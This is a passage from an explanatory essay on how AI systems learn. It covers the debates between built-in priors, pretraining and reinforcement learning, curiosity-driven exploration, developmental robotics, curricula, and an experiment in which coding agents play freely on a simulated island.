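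Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on samples of different sizes from a collection of about 300 million labelled images. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that required similar computing when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better when they were trained on 90 million. After training on the whole collection, the largest transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. The best comparable convolutional network scored 87.54% and took about four times as much computing to train.

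The trained transformer had also learned some of the structure that was not built into it. It gave neighbouring patches similar position codes, and parts of its early layers attended mostly to nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does.

Learning theory gives a rough idea of the exchange rate between priors and data. Suppose a learner picks any rule that fits its examples from a set of H possible rules, one of which is correct. To have an error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

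m = (1/ε) · [ln H + ln(1/δ)]

examples. Set both ε and δ to 0.05. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, about 13,900 examples are enough. If a prior cuts the set to 2¹⁰⁰ rules and keeps the correct one, about 1,450 are enough. That saving matters a great deal to someone with 2,000 examples and hardly at all to someone with a million. But if the prior has excluded the correct rule, no amount of data will bring it back. Strict translation symmetry has this drawback, since a blue patch at the top of a photograph is probably sky and one at the bottom may be water.

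LeCun's prediction was therefore largely right, except that the less structured network needed more data as well as more time. For Marcus, the result confirms that priors help when data is scarce, as in robotics or research on rare diseases.

Hugo Touvron and colleagues later trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone. It scored 83.1%, up from the 77.9% that Dosovitskiy's team had reached, largely because it was trained on cropped, shifted and distorted copies of each picture. Those copies encode a person's knowledge that such changes don't alter what a picture shows, so they reintroduced the prior through the data. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that convolutional networks matched vision transformers when both had similar computing budgets and billions of images, so at that scale the prior was unnecessary but did no harm.

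### AlexNot and the ARC puzzles

In 2026 Nicky Case and Nora Danger tried the opposite experiment and removed neural networks altogether. Their *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program made only of explicit symbols and rules. The name plays on AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

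They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after", and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't write the answers in beforehand. The designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the rest combine several rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that AI systems of the time had particular difficulty with interacting rules.

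AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the core concepts that people share, suggest where to look. An evolutionary search then generates candidate programs, keeps the better ones and varies them. The score for each candidate combines its complexity with its errors:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

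Suppose a puzzle has three "after" grids of 100 cells in ten colours. Listing them cell by cell takes about 1,000 bits and doesn't help predict the new grid. If the rule "mirror the grid from left to right" takes 20 bits to write and makes no mistakes, it compresses the data fiftyfold and also predicts the answer. AlexNot keeps many candidate rules and weighs them against one another, in steps a person can read, to produce a range of answers with different probabilities.

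The program scored 13.33% on the public question set, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 contest winner, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24.03% on a private set at about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). That is more than 5,000 times as expensive. These running costs exclude NVARC's training and the time Case and Danger spent writing the pattern-matchers.

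Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, about 7.5 points above NVARC's earlier score. If all three scores came from the same puzzles, NVARC missed more than half of those that AlexNot solved. The puzzle sets probably differ, so this is a rough estimate. Still, a gain of that size suggests that hand-written concepts and a trained network fail on different puzzles.

A score of 13.33% is impressive for a system with no training data. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored 60%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. But ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 put newer large models far higher, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

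Smaller systems improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard without internet access, using an open language model and four modest graphics processors. Like AlexNot, it writes programs and tests them against the examples, but a pretrained model proposes the programs, whereas AlexNot relies on hand-written pattern-matchers and evolution. The two systems differ in many other ways, and Frieder credits no single component. Even so, pretraining seems to be a far better source of good guesses than any set of concepts that two people could write down.

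Pretraining on human text may not be essential either. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, slightly more than AlexNot and NVARC together.

Chollet's definition leaves some room for the nativist view, because a high score after training on trillions of words can reflect a great deal of experience and only moderate efficiency. AlexNot scores 13% with a handful of examples per puzzle, though by Chollet's definition its hand-written concepts also count as priors. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that adding some symbols to AI systems would make them cheaper and easier to check, but they don't want a return to purely symbolic AI.

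### Whether a network can learn the structure

The main reply to the nativists is that large models have learned much of this structure from data. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun made this argument about symbol manipulation, the rule-based handling of symbols in algebra and logic. They accepted that human-like AI needs it but denied that engineers have to hard-code it. In their view, symbols began as a cultural invention for coordinating people, so a network can learn to use them from examples, as people do. They conceded that models at the time did this unreliably. For example, an image generator asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel sometimes drew a pink beagle.

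In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus answered that he had never thought it impossible for systems to learn symbol manipulation. He sorted systems into those that have it built in, those that can acquire it with suitable training, and those that can't. He placed the deep learning systems of 2022 in the last group, citing the model Minerva, which still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. He also argued that a system that learns to combine symbols with neural networks is still a hybrid, and that something innate must make the learning possible.

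His placement of deep learning looks out of date. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and work of that kind takes long chains of exact symbolic reasoning. Part of the precision of today's models may come from tools that engineers provided, such as calculators and programming languages, which have symbol manipulation built in. But the models had to learn when and how to use them.

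Marcus is right that something must be innate, since every learner needs priors. But that claim is much weaker than his proposal of ten specific innate capacities. A transformer's built-in, general-purpose parts are enough to satisfy the weaker claim, yet none of them contains a concept of causality or of an enduring object, both of which are on his list.

Marcus's latest answer came in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and found that it wrote itself compact notes on such things as the current level, the lengths of the moving parts, and the controls for each operation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

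The notes support Marcus's long-standing view that advanced systems need symbols, but they don't show that engineers have to build the symbols in. Marcus acknowledges that little is known about how Astra works. If Astra learned to write such notes in training, Browning and LeCun can cite the same result in support of their own view.

Marcus now regards robustness as the key question, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The ARC-AGI-3 scores give him some support. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99% with an adapter from OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% and 100% under the same conditions. Faisal explains that the adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between moves. Engineers built in that memory, which raised the scores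 by about 30 to 36 points, but it contains nothing about objects, numbers or causes.

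## The view that human records come first and experience is added

The leading AI companies pretrain a network on human records and then improve it by trial and error, which follows neither Sutton nor Marcus. Composer 2 is one example. Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, that people who defend this order also expect learning from experience to use most of the computing power in future. But unlike Sutton, they want that learning to start from a language model.

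### The cold-start problem

A reinforcement learner that never succeeds by chance gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

Suppose a computer task takes ten correct steps, the agent has 20 possible actions at each step, and it earns a reward only if all ten are right. An agent that acts at random will succeed about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. If imitation learning has already taught it to pick the right action 80% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

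Temporal-difference learning doesn't solve this on its own. If every value estimate starts at zero and no reward has arrived, the correction r + γV(s′) − V(s) is also zero, so no estimate changes.

In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn, however much computing power it uses. Developers now train agents for the same kind of work, but they start from a language model.

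Even after the first success, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.011 bits if the agent succeeds once in a thousand tries. Patel pointed out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Pretraining, by contrast, corrects the model at every token.

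Sutton answers that an agent learns from everything it senses, and that reward is only a small part of this. It can try an action, see what happens and improve its model of the world. He would also reward it for understanding its environment better. Such an agent could learn a lot before its first success, but this doesn't show that it would find a working computer program by chance at an affordable cost.

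### Whether next-token prediction is a goal

Sutton told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that language models don't have one. Patel said their goal was to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence the tokens.

Sutton is right about pretraining, where the next word in the text is the same whatever the model predicts. His objection is much weaker once reinforcement learning begins. Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton granted that these do, in some way, have the goal of finding a proof. He then distinguished mathematics, which he said is mostly computation, from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

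That is a claim about which subjects the method will work in, and it no longer rules out starting from a language model. Software falls between the two cases. A coding agent often can't predict what a command will do on a particular machine, so it has to run it to find out.

### Whether a model of people can serve as a prior

Patel suggested that human text gives a model a good prior, which lets it get some answers right so that reinforcement learning can build on those answers. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that in pretraining there is no truth for the belief to be about, only what some person happened to say. He added that a language model makes no real prediction about what a user will do next, because it won't adjust when the user does something unexpected. Patel answered that models do adjust within a session, for instance when they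 drop an approach that isn't working.

The mathematics mostly favours Patel. In one common form of reinforcement learning for language models, developers reward success and penalise the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is the probability that the starting model gives to action a, r(a) is the reward for that action, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives three possible bug fixes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Only the last one works, and it earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, training raises its probability from 1% to about 60%. The starting model didn't need to know which fix was right. It only needed to give the right one some chance, and the reward supplied the truth afterwards.

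The formula also partly supports Sutton's view. If π₀ assigns an action zero probability, the model will never try it, and no reward can make it more likely. A prior learned from human text may therefore steer a model away from solutions that no person would think of.

In his October reflections, Patel wrote that whether a pretrained network is a model of the world or only a model of people is a semantic question. He cares about whether it helps a system start learning from ground truth, and he says nobody could have trained a model to Olympiad gold from scratch. He cites no experiment for this, but it is plausible because an untrained model would almost never produce a correct solution to learn from. Sutton's distinction between modeling the world and modeling people is also less sharp than he suggests, because human records include error logs, measurements and game scores. To predict those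 well, a model has to predict some of what happens, not only what people say.

### Whether imitation is a short form of reinforcement learning

Patel also argued that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes. In each episode, the model predicts one token, and its reward depends on how much probability it gave to the actual one.

This is nearly correct as mathematics. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to the true next token y. Imitation learning moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely. A reinforcement learner that picks a token and earns 1 for a match moves them, on average, by

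π(y) · ∇ log π(y)

Both learners' average steps point in the same direction, but the size of the trial-and-error learner's step depends on its chance of guessing right. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and no training, that chance is about one in 100,000, so its average step is about 100,000 times smaller than the imitator's. The imitator avoids this problem because it sees the right answer after every guess, whereas the trial-and-error learner finds out only whether its guess was right. Patel's comparison therefore leaves out the difference that makes pretraining useful for overcoming a cold start.

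Patel and Sutton also disagreed about whether imitation matters in nature. Patel said that children copy the sounds their mothers make. Sutton replied that nobody shows an infant which muscles to move, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Karpathy later agreed with Sutton about muscle control, since an animal may watch a demonstration but other animals don't move its body for it.

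Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. Nobody could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial-and-error learning, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain what people can do that squirrels can't, such as reaching the moon. Accumulated knowledge is hard to dismiss as a small addition for a company that wants its systems to write software or do scientific research.

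### Whether human knowledge locks developers in

Sutton accepted that developers could, in principle, start with human knowledge and add a more scalable method later. But he said this has always turned out badly in practice. People get attached to the approach based on human knowledge, and rivals with a truly scalable method overtake them. He admitted that his point about people getting attached was speculation.

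Patel replied with a comparison from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply is finite, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and burning coal didn't prevent the later move to solar. Patel also pointed out that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was better than AlphaGo, which started from them, but that both were superhuman. He concluded that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at a large enough scale.

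In Go, AlphaZero suggests that Sutton may be right about which method performs better in the end, while AlphaGo suggests that Patel may be right about which reaches superhuman performance first. AlphaZero also had a different architecture, so comparing the two programs doesn't isolate the effect of human records.

The companies' rapid move into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2025 is evidence that they haven't become locked in to imitation. Patel's own summary of Sutton's case contains a stronger version of the worry about lock-in, which is that people still build the environments for this reinforcement learning, so human labour limits it too.

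Patel conceded that language models learn nothing lasting while people use them, need far too much data, and depend on human records that will run out. If language models reach human-level AI first, he expects the systems they build to follow Sutton's vision.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, published a few days after the interview, Karpathy (2025) agrees with Sutton that language models are not a pure case of the bitter lesson, since people write the pretraining text, curate the later examples and tune the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. But he doubts that anyone has an algorithm that could learn everything from experience in the world.

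Karpathy is not convinced by the two examples usually given as proof that such an algorithm is possible. AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, but Go is a simple, closed environment, which he compares to a harder version of tic-tac-toe. Animals, the other example, don't start from scratch. A baby zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does.

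Evolution gave the zebra its starting point. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can train on internet documents, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution" and offers as one possible solution to the cold-start problem.

Karpathy calls language models ghosts, imperfect statistical copies of what people have written. In *The space of minds*, he traces the difference between ghosts and animals to the pressures that formed them. Animals had to survive in a dangerous physical world full of allies and rivals, where failing at any task could mean death, so they needed fairly general abilities. Language models learned mainly by imitating text, then by collecting rewards on selected tasks, and companies favoured the versions that users liked. A model doesn't die if it fails at a task such as counting the letters in "strawberry", so its abilities can be very uneven. Karpathy thinks further training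 might make ghosts more like animals, but that they might also stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

Karpathy went further in his interview with Patel, saying that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks, only for motor skills such as throwing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he finds he can predict people, including himself, better if he assumes they do use it for intellectual tasks. That is weak evidence, but Karpathy's claim was also a personal impression.

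### Where the comparison breaks down

Patel raised the main objection with Karpathy, which is that the genome is far too small to list the strength of every connection in a brain. It can specify the brain's structure and learning rules, but the connections have to develop as the animal grows and learns. Pretraining sets a network's weights directly, so Patel concluded that it supplies knowledge, whereas evolution supplies a way of finding it.

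Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), likening the genome to the code that engineers write to train a system.

| In nature | Karpathy's counterpart | Byrnes's counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Pretraining | Engineers at work |
| Genome | None given | Training code |
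| Learning during life | Later training and use | The whole of training |
| Adult behaviour | The finished model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

Byrnes's version fits the mechanism better because training code, like a genome, is short and contains almost none of what the system will eventually know. His version also treats pretraining as learning.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out another difference. He is arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly jump as human abilities did, but his argument also applies here. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, after which evolution makes one small change to the genes of the species. AI training doesn't discard billions of learning steps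 for each one that lasts, because what a network learns in pretraining stays in its weights.

Culture let humans avoid some of this waste. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns passes to the next, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He compares this to giving the next generation better training data. Pretraining text is a product of that process, so pretraining seems closer to a vast, passive education than to evolution. Patel observes, however, that evolution produced agents that learn by trial and error and can also imitate, while AI companies first build an imitator and then try to make it an agent.

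Karpathy accepted much of Patel's objection. He answered that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, builds internal procedures such as those behind in-context learning. Building those procedures does resemble what evolution did. He thinks the knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of it and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

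In 2021, Byrnes had raised the related difficulty that the more a system knows at the start, the less pressure there is on it to become good at learning. Evolution avoided this conflict because a genome couldn't hold much knowledge. Language models show that the conflict isn't absolute, since they acquired both knowledge and the ability to learn in context, although Byrnes doubted that in-context learning could extend a model's knowledge indefinitely.

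Karpathy's practical argument doesn't depend on the analogy between pretraining and evolution. A reinforcement learner needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, and pretraining provides one.

### What laboratory leaders expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been the most prominent defender of the view that pretraining and reinforcement learning may be enough. In February 2026 he told Patel that the technology had advanced as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. Patel objected that if a model needs specially built practice environments to learn something like Excel, it must lack the basic way people learn.

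According to the summary *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), Amodei admitted there is a real puzzle here but thought it probably didn't matter. Early language models were trained on a narrow range of text, and later ones became more general as the range widened to the whole internet. He sees reinforcement learning as the same kind of scaling with a different objective. In another interview that month, he said he doubted continual learning was strictly necessary and suggested leaving it out might even be a way to make AI systems safe.

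Amodei's argument is an extrapolation. It is most convincing for skills that many workplaces share, because a company can build practice environments for those. It is less convincing for what Sutton called the idiosyncrasies of a particular job, such as what one client likes. Nobody can put those into training beforehand, so the model has to pick them up from its context or notes.

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less satisfied with scaling. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that another age of research would begin in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026) adds that he agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

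People at Anthropic still see a use for continual learning. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that it may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In May 2026, Sutton was still calling continual learning unreliable. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks researchers are too fascinated by the problem, and that larger systems will have something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

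Patel was more doubtful about existing models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that businesses outside software were making little use of them because the models lacked important abilities, and that blaming slow adoption was a poor excuse. He still expected that, within a decade or two, there would be human-like AI that can pool what its copies learn.

Byrnes gave the most specific reason for thinking that context and notes won't be enough. In the discussion of his 2026 post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not build on what the books teach. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a network has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up such concepts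 for each token. A human student learns the subject over weeks as her brain changes, but the model's weights stay the same, so it would have to make sense of the textbook from scratch at every token.

One commenter replied that the model could write its own explanation of a matrix, read it back and build on it, which would allow it any number of steps. The commenter also said reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that suit the way it reads. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material, which a reader who lacks the concepts can't use. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail the test but thought more scaling might change this.

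Byrnes supported his prediction by observing that language models had not yet given mathematicians useful new concepts. This is only indirect evidence about the thought experiment, because existing models learned most of their mathematics in training, while Byrnes's imaginary model would have to learn an entire field from its context.

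## The view that machines should develop in stages, as children do

AI companies train a network on a huge amount of human writing before it starts to act. Supporters of the developmental view would reverse that order. They would give a machine a few starting abilities and a body, or at least an environment to act in, and let it work up from easy skills to hard ones, as infants roll over before they crawl. They would build in much less knowledge than Marcus wants. They share Sutton's emphasis on experience but care more than he does about its order.

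### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed that machines could develop as children do in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper that introduced the Turing test. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and doubted that this would take more than a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might fill the storage in fifty years if they wasted nothing, and he thought a quicker method was desirable.

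Turing wrote that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Engineers could therefore program a child's mind and leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

Turing didn't expect anyone to find a good child program on the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. He likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, a comparison close to the one Byrnes drew seventy years later. Turing hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

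Turing described training by reward and punishment, and had tried it on a simple machine with limited success. He also saw that it could only be part of the teaching, because if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The same limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards for language models. Turing's solution was to proceed in stages. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and then use orders for much of the teaching.

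Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logic. He also didn't know whether to begin by teaching it an abstract activity such as chess or by giving it good sense organs and teaching it English, and he recommended trying both.

### How a machine can be curious

Children spend much of their time on things that nobody has asked them to do. Researchers try to reproduce this with intrinsic motivation, in which the learner generates its own reward for exploring or learning. Schmidhuber (2010), a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, lists four ingredients: a world model, an algorithm that improves it, a reward that measures the improvement, and a reinforcement learner that seeks this reward. They work together in a loop:

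1. The world model predicts what the agent will observe after an action.
2. The agent acts and compares the result with the prediction. The difference is the prediction error.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the model to reduce such errors.
4. The agent calculates its intrinsic reward from the errors.
5. The reinforcement learner makes actions that led to a high reward more likely.

The difficult choice is how to calculate the reward in step 4. Schmidhuber's early design rewarded prediction error itself, so the agent would seek out whatever it predicted badly, learn to predict it, get "bored" and move on. But in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he pointed out that this fails when part of the world is random, because the agent keeps earning reward there without learning anything. He proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead.

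The usual illustration is a television that shows random noise. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that finds the television while exploring a maze and never leaves, because it cannot predict each new picture.

Suppose the screen turns black or white at random, so that any guess is wrong half the time. Next to it is a toy drum, which the agent can learn to predict. The two possible rewards are

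error reward = current error

progress reward = earlier error − current error

| Round of practice | Screen: error | Screen: progress | Drum: error | Drum: progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that earns the error reward prefers the screen in every round, and its preference grows as it learns the drum. An agent that earns the progress reward gets no reward from the screen. It plays the drum until it has nothing left to learn, then looks for something else.

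Schmidhuber tested the progress reward in a small artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random. The world model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

Progress is harder to measure than the table suggests. After 25 guesses about the screen, luck alone will typically throw off the measured error rate by about 0.1, which can look like progress. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compared ten intrinsic rewards on problems with distractions like this screen. Simple rewards for how much the learner learned worked well, as long as the learner could tell when it had finished learning.

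Researchers returned to prediction error in 2017, with a version meant to ignore anything the agent can't affect, such as an ordinary television. But according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem returned when experimenters gave the agent a remote control, because its own actions could then produce the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described the problem as open. Its proposed solution rewards improvement in the model, as do other recent methods listed in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026). This is Schmidhuber's idea, which is still difficult to put into practice in complex environments.

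### A robot dog on a play mat

Researchers in developmental robotics try to build robots that acquire skills gradually through their own activity, as infants do. In one of the field's best-known projects, described in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) rewarded robots for progress, measured as a drop in prediction error. But a robot that can do several things may seem to make progress when it only switches between them. If its error is 0.6 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it turns its head, switching from gripping to turning looks like progress of 0.5, although the robot has learned nothing. Their algorithm therefore groups experiences from similar situations and measures progress within each group.

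The first test used a simulated robot with wheels, which had to predict its distance from a toy. The robot could make sounds that affected the toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random, and sounds in another made it jump to the robot. In the remaining range the toy stood still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easiest to predict. It later concentrated on keeping the toy still, and rarely made it move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict its distance from the still toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

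The team then put a real robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit.

The robot couldn't walk, but the engineers built in three movements: turning its head, swinging a leg, and crouching to bite. These had five adjustable settings in total. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The engineers also stuck tags on the toys to make them easy to detect.

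The robot had to learn which movements affected which toys. For example, it could detect that it had hit a toy only if it was looking at the toy at the time.

The team recorded how often the robot used each movement, where it looked, and how often it succeeded in biting or hitting a toy. In the run they describe in detail, the robot first looked around, then bit in all directions and swung its leg without looking at the toys. Later it often bit the right toy, and after that it hit the other one.

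To find out how typical this was, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulator on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the experiment 200 more times. The simulated robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and a period of repeated successful hitting in 78%. In 34% of runs it followed the full sequence, looking around first and then making misdirected attempts at both movements before accurate ones.

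The engineers' choices probably influenced that sequence, although nobody programmed it. Biting involved three settings and hitting involved four, so biting was likely to come first.

### Curricula and "starting small"

A person can produce stages more simply by designing a curriculum, an order of training tasks or examples that usually runs from easy to hard. A curriculum can greatly reduce the number of attempts a reinforcement learner needs. In the ten-step computer task with 20 possible actions at each step, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. If a teacher first rewards the correct first step alone, which takes about 20 tries to find, then the first two steps, then three, and so on, an agent that remembers each lesson needs about 200 tries in all.

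But the teacher has to know the intermediate steps. Oudeyer and colleagues object that nobody could design such lessons for the thousands of tasks a robot might need to learn, and that people often misjudge what will be easy for a machine. The best-known experiment on language curricula gives some support to the second objection.

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" has to agree with "boys" and not with "dogs". The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase raised the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points. This time the network succeeded, and it also handled new sentences.

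Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried changing the network while keeping the sentences the same. He first erased its memory after every three or four words, then lengthened the span in stages and finally removed the limit. The network again learned the language, and Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way. He acknowledged that networks learn some other problems best when they see all the data at once.

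Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences. They trained similar networks 240 times on six versions of the language. Starting with simple sentences never gave better results than starting with the full mixture, and often gave worse ones, especially on the version most like Elman's.

The training settings probably explain much of the difference. Elman's initial weights were about a thousand times smaller than Rohde and Plaut's, and his learning rate was 25 times higher. Rohde and Plaut argued that these networks pick up simple patterns first anyway, so nobody has to sort the sentences. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they also questioned the common assumption that children need innate linguistic constraints. Large language models have since learned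 grammar from text not arranged from simple to complex. Curricula therefore seem to matter more for a learner that depends on its own successes than for one that sees the right answer after every guess.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested whether modern AI agents learn anything useful when nobody gives them a task. The MIT-led team connected a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body. Thirteen of these agents each spent 30 hours alone on their own copy of the same island, which had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They received the positions of objects as text and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw things.

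The researchers told each agent that it was curious and easily bored, but gave it no goal. Every hour they reset the island and cleared the model's context, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes, a feature the designers had hidden. Six discovered that a cube goes much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

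Afterwards, each agent had an hour to pursue each of four goals, each time on a fresh copy of the island. The researchers compared these agents with 13 newcomers that used the same model but had empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
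| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar scores overall, and all above 4 blocks |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 against 2 only about 4% of the time.

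The model's weights never changed, so the files must have contained everything the agents learned. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the files. When they deleted every mention of the cube-making trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same. Another agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire without its notes on mid-jump throws, up from 60 seconds with them. A third had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed that note.

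The experiment shows that the agents learned from their time on the island. No group spent 30 hours on assigned practice instead, so we don't know whether free play taught the agents more than that would have. The agents also didn't progress steadily from easy skills to hard ones. One spent most of its last 15 hours laying out patterns, and another never climbed onto a raised platform.

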